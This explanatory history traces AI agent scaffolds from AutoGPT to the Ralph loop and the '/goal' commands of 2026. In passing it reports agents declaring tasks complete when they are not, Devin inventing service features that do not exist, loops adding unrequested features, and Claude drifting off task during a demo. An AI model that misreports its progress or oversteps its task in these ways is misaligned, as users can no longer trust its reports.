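Agents also counted work as done when it wasn't. In BabyAGI, any text the model returned became the "result" of a task and the basis for new ones. AutoGPT stopped when the model chose the command that declared the task complete, even if it wasn't. Shinn and colleagues found a small-scale version of this problem in ALFWorld, where agents commonly failed because they believed they held an object they had never picked up. They then took many more actions based on that belief and could not trace the mistake.

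The price cuts in OpenAI's *New models and developer products announced at DevDay* (2023) imply that GPT-4 had cost $0.03 per 1,000 tokens (pieces of words) of input and $0.06 per 1,000 of output. At those prices, an AutoGPT step that sent 4,000 tokens and got 300 back would cost about 14 cents, and a run of 50 such steps would cost about $7, whether or not it succeeded.

The best measurement of how AutoGPT performed came in November. Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023), in *GAIA*, introduced 466 questions that are simple for people but take several steps, such as finding the enrolment figure for a particular clinical trial on a government website. One of the authors worked at AutoGPT. Level 1 questions need at most about five steps, level 2 questions between five and ten, and level 3 questions any number. People answered 92% correctly. *MMAC-Copilot* (2024) lists scores on the private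 test questions:

| System | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 9.7% | 1.9% | 0% |
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 | 15.1% | 0.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4 with plugins chosen by a person | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% |

Mialon and colleagues found AutoGPT slow and its results disappointing. Its loop helped a little on the shortest questions and not at all on longer ones. GPT-4 did much better when a person picked the plugins for each question, which suggests that choosing the right tool was a large part of AutoGPT's difficulty. The researchers also thought the way AutoGPT called GPT-4 might have lowered its score.

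### How small errors add up

Even a fairly reliable agent will often fail at long tasks if every step has to go right. If each step succeeds with probability *p* and errors are independent, the chance of completing *n* steps without an error is *p*ⁿ. A 20-step task therefore succeeds about 36% of the time when each step has a 95% chance of success, and about 82% of the time when each step has a 99% chance.

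| Reliability per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

If GAIA's level 2 questions took twice as many steps as its level 1 questions and were otherwise the same, a system's level 2 score should be roughly the square of its level 1 score. That gives 9% for GPT-4 with plugins, which scored 9.7%, and 2% for AutoGPT, which scored 0.6%. The close match for GPT-4 may be partly luck, since level 2 questions also require combinations of tools.

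The formula assumes that errors fall evenly across tasks, which they rarely do. Suppose an agent never errs on half its tasks and is right on 90% of steps in the other half. It still averages 95% per step, but it completes 56% of 20-step tasks instead of 36%, because its mistakes are concentrated in runs that would probably fail anyway.

More importantly, the formula doesn't account for agents correcting their errors. If an agent gets 95% of steps right the first time and then notices and fixes four out of five of its mistakes, errors remain in only 1% of steps. This raises its success rate over 20 steps from 36% to 82%.

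*Reflexion* contains evidence that repair works. Using its notes, the agent completed 130 of the 134 ALFWorld tasks over 12 trials. ReAct alone, which could also restart after a failure, stopped improving after six or seven trials and finished about 22 percentage points lower. In *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making*, Yang, Yue and He (2023) improved AutoGPT-style agents differently, by showing them suggestions from a model trained on the task.

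However, ALFWorld resets after each failed attempt, but an agent that has sent an email or paid for the wrong item cannot start over. An agent also does harm when it "repairs" correct work, as in the Rust experiment without tests.

Better models can improve both the first attempt and the repair. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) tested agents on GAIA's public questions, and the best answered 64.8% of them. Those agents used newer scaffolds as well as newer models, so the comparison with AutoGPT doesn't isolate the model's contribution. Two quite different scaffolds scored within a point of each other with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, but seven points apart with Claude Opus 4.

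### What OpenAI released instead

On 6 November 2023, seven months after AutoGPT appeared, OpenAI launched two products that took over parts of an agent's scaffold. OpenAI described the Assistants API, released in beta to all developers, as a first step towards helping them build "agent-like experiences" in their own programs. Custom GPTs, announced in OpenAI's *Introducing GPTs* (2023), let anyone with a paid account set up a version of ChatGPT without writing code, by combining instructions, reference files and tools.

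The Assistants API addressed several problems that AutoGPT's users had struggled with. A developer could add messages to a "thread" of any length, and OpenAI stored the thread and decided how to fit it into the context window. The API also included Code Interpreter, and it could search uploaded documents without the developer having to maintain a vector database.

Other actions still went through function calling, so the developer's program had to carry them out. Sample code in *AutoGPT and BabyAGI*, a retrospective on the two projects, shows that the program also had to create the assistant and the thread, add a message and start the run.

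Custom GPTs could also act through outside services. Platformer's *How OpenAI is building a path toward AI agents* describes how an OpenAI employee at the launch event had a GPT check her calendar for conflicts and message a colleague in Slack about one of them. Willison (2023), in *Exploring GPTs*, at first thought GPTs were little more than a wrapper around GPT-4 with "pre-baked prompts", but he came to find the combination of features more interesting.

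| Part of the work | Assistants API | Custom GPTs |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the history | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Running Python, searching files | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Other actions | The developer's program | Services that the GPT's creator connects |
| Starting the next piece of work | The developer's program | The user, with a new message |
| Judging whether the goal has been met | The developer or user | The user |

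Neither product kept a list of its own tasks or continued to create new ones after the user left. A developer could add this by writing a program that started one run after another, but would also have to supply the stopping rule, spending limit and any requests for approval.

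## 2024 to mid-2025: labs release agents that work on their own

With OpenAI's Assistants API and custom GPTs, a person or an outside program still had to start each new piece of work. Between September 2024 and July 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released systems that could do more without help. They could check their own reasoning, operate a browser, research a question or repair a program. Open projects had already attempted all four. The labs also trained models specifically for this work, which few outsiders could afford to do.

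### Self-correction moves into the model

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its first "reasoning model", in ChatGPT and to some API customers. o1 writes a long chain of thought before it answers, but users see only a summary. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reinforcement learning taught the model to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try another approach when the first one fails. Researchers had been using prompts to get similar behaviour since 2022.

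In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. In maths, the score can depend on whether the final answer is right. If the model is right more often when it rechecks a sum or abandons a dead end, it learns to do these things more, even if nobody writes examples of them. OpenAI did not publish its exact procedure for training o1, so *o1 a technical primer*, an outside analysis, infers which kinds of training could have produced the behaviour OpenAI described.

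On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics exam, GPT-4o solved 9% of the problems in a single attempt, o1-preview solved 45% and the full o1 solved 74%. Scores rose with more training and with more time to reason.

The resemblance to Reflexion, which had models write notes on their failed attempts, is only partial:

| | Reflexion (March 2023) | o1 (September 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The prompt, which gains notes | The model itself, during training |
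| When it corrects mistakes | Between complete attempts | While reasoning towards one answer |
| Evidence of a mistake | Tests, rules or another model's verdict | The model's own reasoning |
| What the next attempt inherits | One to three notes | Nothing, unless the scaffold saves it |

Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own draft, is a closer match because it also usually works without an outside check. Both methods date from March 2023, so the lag is about 18 months either way. But Self-Refine barely improved GPT-4's maths, while maths is one of the subjects in which o1 improved most. The comparison isn't quite fair, since Self-Refine's problems were easier and left GPT-4 little room to improve. Still, training seems to have given o1 an ability to find its own errors that prompting alone mostly failed to bring out.

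Checks outside the model remained useful. OpenAI trained a version of o1 further on programming and tested it under the rules of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allow 50 submissions per problem. The model wrote many candidate programs, and the scaffold chose which to submit, partly by running them against public tests and tests the model had written. This system scored 213 points, compared with an average of 156 for submissions chosen at random.

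Training made some prompts unnecessary. Cognition, the start-up that makes the coding agent Devin, reports in *A review of OpenAI’s o1 and how we evaluate coding agents* that o1-preview often backtracked before reaching the right solution. Developers had commonly told earlier models to "think out loud", but o1 often did better when asked only for the final answer.

The education company DeepLearning.AI connected o1 with the earlier scaffolds. Its review of 2024, *Agents Ascendant*, attributes "agentic loops" to o1 and lists ReAct, Self-Refine and Reflexion among the foundations of agentic AI. Its *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought* presents training a model to reflect and iterate as an alternative to building those steps into a workflow. OpenAI's announcement mentions neither Reflexion nor Self-Refine. How OpenAI arrived at o1 is unknown, and it could have done so from chain-of-thought prompting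 alone.

### Controlling a browser through text

On 29 September 2022, about a week before the ReAct paper, former GitHub chief executive Nat Friedman posted a demonstration of GPT-3 operating the Chrome browser (natfriedman, 2022). He was inspired by an earlier hack in which Sharif Shameem gave GPT-3 access to Chrome with the objective "please buy me Airpods". Ecosyste.ms dates Friedman's repository, natbot, to a few minutes after his post.

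As Willison (2022) explained the next day, natbot opened a page with Playwright, a tool for automating browsers, and gave GPT-3 a text version of the page's DOM. The DOM is the browser's internal list of everything on the page, such as links, buttons and text boxes. A much simplified version of a shop's front page might look like this:

```
link 3       "Help"
text box 5   "Search the shop"
button 6     "Go"
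```

The model can reply with a command to type "AirPods" in box 5 and click button 6. The scaffold carries out the command and sends the model a description of the new page. This is the same loop as in WebGPT, but on live websites with working buttons.

Text-based control works with models that cannot process images, and numbering the buttons gives the model exact targets. However, a real page can have thousands of elements. Friedman said the hardest part had been turning the DOM into something GPT-3 could read in a single prompt. One person who replied had built a similar tool, found that simplifying the page lost useful information, and suggested machine vision instead. Another reported that Walmart's site blocked the program as a bot after about five seconds. Friedman called *natbot* a toy, and its to-do list includes a better prompt, a better text version of the page and the ability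 to switch between tabs.

### Controlling a computer through screenshots

Anthropic took the visual approach with "computer use", which it released as a public beta for developers on 22 October 2024 (*Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku*, 2024). The developer's program sends the model a screenshot, and the model replies with an action, such as a click 612 pixels from the left edge and 88 from the top. The program moves the pointer, clicks and sends a new screenshot. This works with almost any program that people operate on a screen, including those with no DOM.

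Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* describes training Claude to count pixels so that it could click in the right place. The training used a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, without internet access, and the skill carried over to other software faster than the researchers expected. But Claude saw the screen as a series of still images, so it could miss brief notifications, and it could not yet drag or zoom. While Anthropic was recording demonstrations, Claude accidentally stopped one recording and, in another, left a coding task to look at photographs of Yellowstone National Park.

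Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* advises developers to shrink large screenshots before sending them. Otherwise the API shrinks them, and the positions the model returns may not match the original screen.

Claude completed 14.9% of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, or 22.0% when allowed more steps. The next-best system of the same kind completed just under 8%, and people usually complete 70–75%. Anthropic released computer use anyway, arguing that the feature mainly helped a model apply skills it already had. It preferred to release the feature early and deal with the safety problems before more dangerous models arrived.

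At first it was available only to developers, who had to supply the computer. Operator, which OpenAI released to US Pro subscribers on 23 January 2025, ran the browser for them. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) explains that Operator's model combined GPT-4o's ability to interpret images with reinforcement learning. At each step, the scaffold added a screenshot to the context, and the model reasoned about what to do, then clicked, scrolled or typed. The model completed 38.1% of the tasks in the OSWorld benchmark.

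OpenAI also published results from a few trials of Operator, which show how unevenly it performed:

| Task | Successes in 10 attempts |
|---|---|
| Enter a shopping list in a to-do app | 10 |
| Find a suitable townhouse in Seattle | 3 |
| Find a London concert hall for a given day and budget | 3 |
| The same search, with exact hours and a hint to use the site's filters | 8 |
| Format text in an unfamiliar web editor | 4 |

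OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) adds that OpenAI trained the model to have users enter passwords and payment details themselves.

OpenAI brought these abilities into ChatGPT for Pro, Plus and Team subscribers on 17 July 2025 (*Introducing ChatGPT agent*, 2025). The model chose among a visual browser, a text-based browser and a command line. Text-based control had returned because it is more efficient for reading large amounts of text. OpenAI judged that the extra tools and larger number of users made the overall risk higher than Operator's. Enterprise and Education customers got access on 8 August, according to OpenAI's release notes, *ChatGPT agent* (2025).

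Models have since become much better at this. Claude scored 72.5% on OSWorld in February 2026, about the same as a person, according to the developer site vibecodehq.

Anthropic's beta came almost 25 months after natbot, and Operator came three months after that. This counts control of a graphical interface as one technique. The lag would be shorter if measured from the first open agent that used screenshots.

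There is little sign that either lab copied natbot. Friedman credited Shameem's hack and Adept, a start-up working on similar software. WebGPT was nine months older than natbot. Anthropic credits its own work on tools and images. OpenAI credits years of research on images and reasoning, and Operator's contributor list suggests that some of the team's experience came from inside the company. One of its two overall research leads was Reiichiro Nakano, WebGPT's first author. The core contributors include a Shunyu Yao, apparently the first author of ReAct. OpenAI most likely developed Operator independently.

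### Research agents

A research agent takes a question and returns a report with sources. Suppose a user asks whether free public transport reduces car traffic. The agent goes through four stages:

1. **Plan.** The model divides the question into smaller ones, such as which cities have tried free transport and what happened to their traffic.
2. **Search.** It writes queries for each smaller question, and the scaffold sends them to a search engine.
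3. **Read.** The scaffold fetches promising pages, and the model saves relevant passages with their addresses.
4. **Write.** The model turns the saved passages into a report with citations.

An agent may need to plan again after reading a page. For example, if it reads that most new bus passengers used to walk, it needs to find out whether this happened elsewhere.

GPT Researcher, an open-source project by the programmer Assaf Elovic, automated researching and writing a report in mid-2023. One call to a model planned the questions, other calls gathered material on each, and a final call wrote the report. A fixed sequence like this is cheap to run and reliably finishes, but it can follow up an unexpected finding only if the developer has built in a way to do so.

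Google released Gemini Deep Research to paying subscribers in December 2024, about a year and a half after GPT Researcher. It showed users its plan and let them change it before it began. OpenAI's deep research followed in February 2025 and used a version of the o3 reasoning model trained for browsing. VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer* describes deep research's browser as text-only. The model could choose its next search based on what it had just read, as WebGPT's model had in 2021. Deep research couldn't log in to sites or use their filters, which was one reason OpenAI later merged it with Operator. The combined agent scored 68.9% on BrowseComp, OpenAI's benchmark of hard-to-find facts, which was 17.4 percentage points more than deep research.

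Developers at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, built an open copy of OpenAI's Deep Research in about a day. It answered about 55% of the public questions in the GAIA benchmark correctly, compared with about 67% for OpenAI's version. The developers used OpenAI's own o1 model and adapted a text browser from an existing Microsoft project. Their speed suggests that the scaffold was easy to reproduce once those parts existed. OpenAI's special training may explain much of the gap in scores, although the scaffolds also differed.

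OpenAI had an in-house precedent for deep research in WebGPT, but how Google developed its version is unknown. *A Blue Ocean Turns Red in &lt;18 Months* argues that large companies usually copy AI products less than 18 months after the first demo, which often comes from an open-source developer. It lists research agents, browser control and coding agents as examples. Research agents took about that long if GPT Researcher was the first demo, but browser control took longer.

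### Aider and SWE-agent

The programmer Paul Gauthier published aider, an open-source coding assistant for the terminal, in spring 2023. The user chose which files to include and described a change. Aider then had a model write the edits, applied them and saved each set in the project's version history, so a bad edit was easy to undo. In early versions, the user made most of the decisions about what to do next.

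*SWE-agent* (2024), from researchers at Princeton, let the model choose each action after seeing the result of the last one. The researchers argued that a model needs an interface designed for it, just as human programmers benefit from a good code editor. SWE-agent displayed files 100 lines at a time, returned short lists of search results and rejected any edit that introduced a syntax error. The researchers changed one part of the interface at a time and tested GPT-4 Turbo on 300 problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real GitHub issues that an agent has to fix.

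| Interface | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Complete SWE-agent interface | 18.0% |
| Edits without the syntax check | 15.0% |
| No special editing command | 10.3% |
| Whole files instead of 100 lines | 12.7% |
| No special search commands | 15.7% |
| Search results shown one at a time | 12.0% |
| Ordinary Linux command line only | 11.0% |

Showing search results one at a time was worse than having no search commands, because the agent tended to go through every result and fill its context window. Each percentage point represents only three problems, so the smaller differences could be due to chance, but the gap between the complete interface and an ordinary command line is 21 problems.

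The scaffold can still matter a lot for smaller models. In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) tested the open model Qwen3-32B on 500 SWE-bench problems. It solved 29.0% with the open-source scaffold OpenHands and 8.0% with mini-swe-agent, which has about 100 lines of code and gives the model only a command line. *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) regards special interfaces like SWE-agent's as a temporary solution and argues that developers should redesign the underlying software for agents.

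### Devin

Cognition announced Devin in March 2024 as an autonomous software engineer. Users gave it tasks through the messaging app Slack, and it worked in an isolated environment with a browser, a code editor and a command line. Cognition reported that Devin solved 13.86% of SWE-bench issues, about three times as many as earlier systems. Only selected users had access until general release in December. Devin does not count as a lab product because Cognition was a start-up that built on other companies' models.

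Answer.AI, a small research company, used Devin for a month and published the results in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025). Devin completed three of 20 tasks and failed 14, and the other three were inconclusive. It succeeded at moving data from Notion, a note-taking app, into Google Sheets, and at building a tracker for the planets' historical positions. But when the team asked it to combine several applications in a way their hosting service didn't support, it spent more than a day trying and made up features that the service didn't have. On another task, a team member spent several hours on Devin's attempts, then gave up and wrote the feature in about 90 minutes.

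Answer.AI's team could not predict which tasks Devin would complete, so someone had to check everything. Some of the failures involved Answer.AI's less common tools, which may have made the test harder than usual. But *Testing Devin* (2024) describes a similar experience by an engineer at the AI company Liquid AI. Devin used $212 in credits on ten tasks, completing one fully and one partly. Across the two tests, it fully completed four of 30 tasks.

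### Claude Code

Boris Cherny joined Anthropic in September 2024 and began experimenting with its public API. He tells Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer* that he used the terminal so he wouldn't have to build an app. An early version of Claude Code could tell him what music he was playing by writing a small program to query his music player. He recalls in Latent Space's 2025 interview, *Claude Code*, that the tool suddenly became very useful once he let it run commands and write code.

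The tool spread from the people sitting near Cherny to the rest of the company. According to Platformer, 20% of Anthropic's engineers used it on the day of its first internal release. Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026) reports that engineers used it for months before the public could. Anthropic released it as a research preview in February 2025, at most five months after Cherny's first experiments. For much of that time, engineers at a frontier lab were using a working agent daily, but there was no public release that outsiders could date.

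Claude Code's builders kept the scaffold simple. Cherny told Latent Space that the team had looked at the research on memory and at outside products, and had many elaborate ideas. In the end it settled for storing memory in a plain text file and having Claude write a summary for compaction.

The evidence that outside tools influenced Claude Code is mixed. A listener's notes on the interview, *Insights on Claude Code (from Latent Space Podcast)*, list aider as an inspiration, along with Clyde, a slow internal Anthropic tool that could already write code changes. In the interview, Cherny says Anthropic's staff used rival tools and were "big fans". But he told Platformer in 2026 that the coding products of the time were all code editors or extensions to them. Aider had already been available as a terminal tool for more than a year, although he may not have counted a free project as a product.

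Aider probably influenced the idea of a coding agent in the terminal, while Clyde and Cherny's own experiments shaped what Anthropic built. The listener's notes are second-hand, so they are weaker evidence than a credit from Anthropic would be. Aider and SWE-agent were both public before Cherny started, so the dates can't establish independent invention.

The lag depends on which project you count from:

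| Starting point | What it shared with Claude Code | Time to Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT, March 2023 | A general loop that could run commands and edit files | About 23 months |
| Aider, spring 2023 | Code editing from the terminal | About 21 months |
| SWE-agent, spring 2024 | A loop for finding, editing and testing code | About 11 months |

SWE-agent is the best technical match. AutoGPT is a better starting point for tracing when a model could first run commands unattended, since it could do so long before it could do so well. In *The Evolution of the Agent Harness*, McAteer (2026) attributes Claude Code's success to its timing, because models had by then become reliable enough to work in such a loop.

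### Codex

OpenAI released Codex CLI, its open-source terminal agent, in April 2025. On 16 May it added a research preview of a cloud agent, also called Codex, for ChatGPT's Pro, Business and Enterprise customers. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) describes an agent that worked on each task in a separate container, initially without internet access. Tasks took between 1 and 30 minutes, and users could run several at once. Codex presented its changes with records of the commands and tests it had run, so users could check them. OpenAI's engineers were already using it for routine work such as renaming things and writing tests.

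The cloud agent used codex-1, a version of o3 that OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks. The model learned, among other things, to run tests repeatedly until they passed. Reflexion had used a scaffold to put GPT-4 through a similar cycle in 2023. Both used outside feedback, but codex-1 had been trained to use it and did not need a separate written reflection after each failure.

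Training a model for one scaffold can make it worse in others. Thangarajah and colleagues tested SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B, a version of Qwen3-32B that other researchers had trained on coding tasks. It solved 52.6% of problems in OpenHands, where it had been trained, and 44.2% in Claude Code. In OpenCode, another open-source scaffold, it solved only 8.4%, mainly because OpenCode could not parse its tool calls. A lab that develops its model and scaffold together can avoid this problem. Open-source developers can copy the scaffold, but they would have to train their own model to fit it.

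## 2025 and 2026: memory, skills, sub-agents and unattended loops

By mid-2025, coding agents from OpenAI and Anthropic could find, edit and test code on their own. But they carried little from one session to the next, and they stopped whenever the model treated the task as finished. Over the following year the labs added better memory, reusable skills, sub-agents and commands that keep an agent working until it reaches a goal. Researchers had published versions of memory, skills and sub-agents in 2023. The idea of keeping an agent working until it reaches a goal spread from one programmer's blog post, the best-documented case of labs taking up an idea from outside.

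### Memory

A computer keeps the data it is using in a small, fast memory and the rest on a larger disk, and its operating system moves data between them. *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, University of California, Berkeley, October 2023) applied this arrangement to language models, with the context window as the fast memory.

MemGPT's prompt contains fixed instructions, a short notepad of important facts and a queue of recent messages. A database outside the prompt stores every past message, and a second store holds documents and longer notes. The model edits the notepad and searches both stores through tool calls. When the prompt fills about 70% of the context window, the scaffold warns the model, which can then save anything it will need. When the window is full, the scaffold removes about half the queue and adds a summary of what it removed.

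Suppose a user mentions in March that her son is allergic to peanuts, and in June asks for ideas for his birthday cake. By then, the March message is no longer in the prompt. If the model wrote the allergy on the notepad, that note is still in the prompt. Otherwise, the model can search the old messages. AutoGPT had retrieved old text automatically, by similarity, so the model had less control over what came back.

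The researchers tested MemGPT with questions about earlier chat sessions. GPT-4 answered 32.1% correctly when it had only a summary of those sessions, and 92.5% with MemGPT. Much of the gain probably comes from having the original text available, since summaries drop most details. GPT-3.5 reached only 66.9% with the same scaffold.

OpenAI began testing memory in ChatGPT with a small share of users on 13 February 2024, four months after MemGPT. ChatGPT saves short notes about the user, and the scaffold adds them to later conversations. In OpenAI's example, a user mentions that her toddler loves jellyfish, and ChatGPT later suggests a jellyfish for the child's birthday card. The feature resembles MemGPT's notepad, but not its system for moving text in and out of a full context window. In April 2025 OpenAI also let ChatGPT draw on past conversations.

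The memory tool that Anthropic released in beta on 29 September 2025 is a closer match. The model issues commands to read, create, edit or delete files in a memory folder, and the developer's program carries them out. Anthropic released it alongside a feature that removes old tool results from the prompt as the context window fills. On an internal test of long search tasks, removing old results improved performance by 29% on its own and by 39% when combined with the memory tool.

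The lag for memory is four months if saved notes count as memory, and almost two years if the model has to manage its own storage. How either lab arrived at its design is unknown, but Claude Code already kept notes in text files, so Anthropic had an in-house precedent for storage managed by the model.

### Skills

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, May 2023), from a team that included Nvidia researchers, used GPT-4 to control a character in Minecraft. GPT-4 wrote small JavaScript programs, such as one for fighting a zombie, and the scaffold ran them in the game. If a program failed, GPT-4 received the error messages and the state of the game and could try again, for up to four rounds. GPT-4 also checked, in a separate request, whether the task was done.

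Voyager saved programs that worked in a library, with a description of each. For a new task, the scaffold looked up the five programs with the most relevant descriptions and put them in the prompt, so that new programs could call old ones. Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds, 3.3 times as many as the earlier methods tested. Its progress levelled off without the library, and AutoGPT did better in the same game when given Voyager's library.

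Anthropic launched Agent Skills on 16 October 2025. Each skill is a folder, and one for checking invoices might look like this:

```
invoice-checks/
  SKILL.md       name, short description, full instructions
  vat-rules.md   details that only some invoices need
  add_up.py      a script that checks the totals
```

At the start of a session, the scaffold puts only the name and description of each skill in the prompt. If a task seems to call for the skill, the model opens the rest of `SKILL.md`, and it reads the tax rules only if an invoice needs them. It can run the script without reading it. With 50 skills, descriptions of 60 tokens each take up 3,000 tokens, while loading full instructions of 2,000 tokens each would take up 100,000.

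*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how a team at OpenAI built a software product in which Codex wrote all of the roughly one million lines of code. The team first put all its guidance in one large instruction file, but the file crowded out the task, went out of date and was hard to check. They replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that pointed the agent to fuller documents. Agent Skills uses the same principle, although the team was organizing a single project's documents.

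Agent Skills came out almost 29 months after Voyager. Voyager's agent wrote its own skills and kept only those that passed a check, whereas people write most Agent Skills, sometimes with a model's help. Anthropic said it hoped agents would eventually create and test their own. Voyager is therefore an early example of a similar technique, but it may not have been the source of Agent Skills.

A much later project, a collection of coding skills called Superpowers, began on 9 October 2025, a week before Anthropic announced its skills. It was the most-starred of the 246 public code repositories surveyed in *The State Of AI Harness Engineering 2026* (Zaninotto, 2026), which dated each repository's first commit (saved change). The API label for Anthropic's skills is dated 2 October, though, so Anthropic's own version was already well under way when Superpowers began.

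### Sub-agents

Multi-agent systems were a popular research subject in 2023. *CAMEL*, published in March by researchers at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia, had two copies of a model talk to each other. One played a user who gave instructions, such as a stock trader, and the other played an assistant who followed them, such as a Python programmer. Some conversations failed because the assistant started giving the instructions, or because the two kept thanking each other or saying goodbye indefinitely.

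*MetaGPT*, from that summer, imposed more order by copying the procedures of a software company. Agents with roles such as product manager, architect and engineer handed each other written documents instead of chatting. Microsoft's AutoGen, from the same summer, was a general toolkit that let developers define their own agents and decide when each one spoke. For example, one agent could write a program, and another could run it and reply with the error message.

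The labs' products mostly dropped the conversations between agents. Instead, a lead agent assigns tasks, and each sub-agent works alone and reports back. In *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), Anthropic described the system behind Claude's Research feature, launched that April. The lead agent writes a plan and saves it to memory in case its context window overflows. It then starts several sub-agents that search in parallel, and a final agent adds the citations. Early versions sometimes started 50 sub-agents for a simple question.

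Anthropic's multi-agent system, with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as sub-agents, did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone on the company's internal research test. One task, which was easy to divide up, was to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The system was also expensive to run, because Anthropic's multi-agent systems typically used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, compared with about four times as many for its single agents.

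The multi-agent systems used nearly four times as many tokens as single agents. Anthropic found that token use explained 80% of the variation in performance on the BrowseComp benchmark. Some of the 90% gain therefore probably came from using more tokens, and Anthropic did not report how a single agent would have done with the same number. It also judged most coding tasks less suitable for multi-agent systems, because fewer of their parts can be done in parallel.

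Claude Code nevertheless gained user-defined sub-agents in July 2025, and Codex followed in early 2026. In both, the user writes a file that gives the sub-agent a name, a description and instructions. The software engineer Addy Osmani thinks sub-agents are most useful for checking work, because a model is "way too nice" when it grades its own code, and another agent with different instructions can catch what the first one missed. Lopopolo's team at OpenAI worked this way, leaving almost all code review to agents.

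Claude's Research feature came about 25 months after CAMEL and about 20 months after AutoGen. AutoGPT's commands for starting other agents also date from spring 2023. None of these is a very close match for the commercial products, because the 2023 systems used extra agents mainly to play different roles, while the products use them mainly to get more context windows.

### The Ralph loop

In 2025 Geoffrey Huntley, a programmer in Australia, described a way to keep a coding agent working all night. He named it after Ralph Wiggum, a character in *The Simpsons* who keeps going despite setbacks. With the name of the agent simplified, the whole program is one line:

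```
while :; do cat PROMPT.md | agent ; done
```

The script sends a file of instructions to a coding agent. When the agent finishes, the script starts a new session with the same file, and repeats this until somebody stops it.

Repeating the same instructions can produce different work because the project's files have changed in the meantime. Osmani (2026), in *Self-Improving Coding Agents*, sets out a fuller version with a list of small tasks. In each round, the agent does the following:

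1. It picks an unfinished task from the list, such as adding a navigation bar.
2. It writes the code and runs the tests.
3. If the tests pass, it saves the change in the project's version history and marks the task as done.
4. It writes down anything the next session should know, such as a part of the code that caused trouble.

The next session starts with an empty context window and reads these files, so each task avoids the old errors and abandoned plans that would build up in a long session. BabyAGI also worked through a task list in a loop in 2023, but its tasks could only produce text. A Ralph loop can run tests, and by 2025 the models inside it could write code that passed them.

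Dex, a developer at the start-up HumanLayer, saw Huntley demonstrate the loop in June 2025 and used it repeatedly that summer. He is enthusiastic about it, but *A Brief History of Ralph* (Dex, 2026) describes uneven results. One loop built him a productivity app from a poor specification that he had not really read, and the output "sucked". Another spent six hours tidying a company's interface code. His colleagues mostly liked the result, but other people had changed the same code in the meantime and the team never used it. Huntley had noticed that a loop left running too long starts adding features nobody asked for, such as support for post-quantum cryptography.

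The successes are more famous. A team at a hackathon produced six repositories overnight, and Huntley used the loop to build a programming language called Cursed over about three months. In the instructions for its own version, Anthropic also mentions a $50,000 contract completed for $297 in API costs. These are selected successes, and there is no count of failed runs for comparison.

### How the labs adopted it

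Accounts differ on when Huntley first described the technique. The software company Tessl says May 2025, while Dex dates the blog post with the script to July. July is the better starting point for measuring the lag because anyone could run the script from then on.

Anthropic published a Claude Code plugin called Ralph Wiggum near the end of 2025. A copy of Anthropic's repository on the code-hosting site GitCode suggests a date of about November, and Dex puts the launch in December, which makes the lag four or five months. The copy includes the note that came with the plugin's first public version. According to the note, the plugin "implements Geoffrey Huntley's 'Ralph Wiggum' technique" and moved to the public marketplace from an internal one. Such plain acknowledgement is rare. Anthropic's staff also had the plugin before the public did, so the idea reached the company in less time than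 the public lag suggests.

The plugin uses a Stop hook, which is code that the scaffold runs whenever the agent is about to finish. The hook blocks the exit and sends the original instructions again. This continues until the model prints an agreed phrase, such as "DONE", or reaches the maximum number of rounds, if the user has set one. A copy of the plugin's page, Anthropic's *Ralph Loop*, lists 196,527 installations.

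Dex was disappointed with it. He found that it failed in confusing ways unless he turned off Claude Code's permission checks. Anthropic had adopted the technique's persistence but kept everything in one session, whereas Dex thinks the point is to divide work among separate context windows.

The first public sign at OpenAI was Lopopolo's article of 11 February 2026. His team had Codex review its own changes, request reviews from other agents and keep revising until those agents approved. He called this "effectively" a Ralph Wiggum loop and linked to the idea. Codex often worked on one task for more than six hours, sometimes while the engineers slept.

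On 30 April, OpenAI added a `/goal` command to Codex CLI. *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* (Willison, 2026), published that day, described it as OpenAI's "own version of the Ralph loop". Willison found that it worked mainly by adding a prompt at the end of each turn telling the model to continue, until the model decides it has met the goal or runs out of its token budget. OpenAI's president confirmed the connection the next day by using Huntley's name for the loop in *codex now has a built in Ralph loop++* (Brockman, 2026). According to *Codex Goal Mode* (Kim), the feature left its experimental stage on 21 May. *Goal Mode* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that it was on by default from version 0.133.0.

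Claude Code got its own `/goal` command in the week of 11 May, as Anthropic's *Week 20 · May 11–15, 2026* (2026) records. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* describes it as a wrapper around a Stop hook, the mechanism the plugin used. The guide does not mention Huntley or OpenAI, but the shared mechanism suggests that the command grew out of the plugin. The identical name, two weeks after OpenAI's release, suggests Anthropic was also influenced by Codex, though the company could have been working on the feature for months.

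| Release | Months after Huntley's script | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's plugin, late 2025 | 4–5 | Names Huntley and his technique |
| Codex `/goal`, 30 April 2026 | 9–10 | OpenAI's president calls it a Ralph loop |
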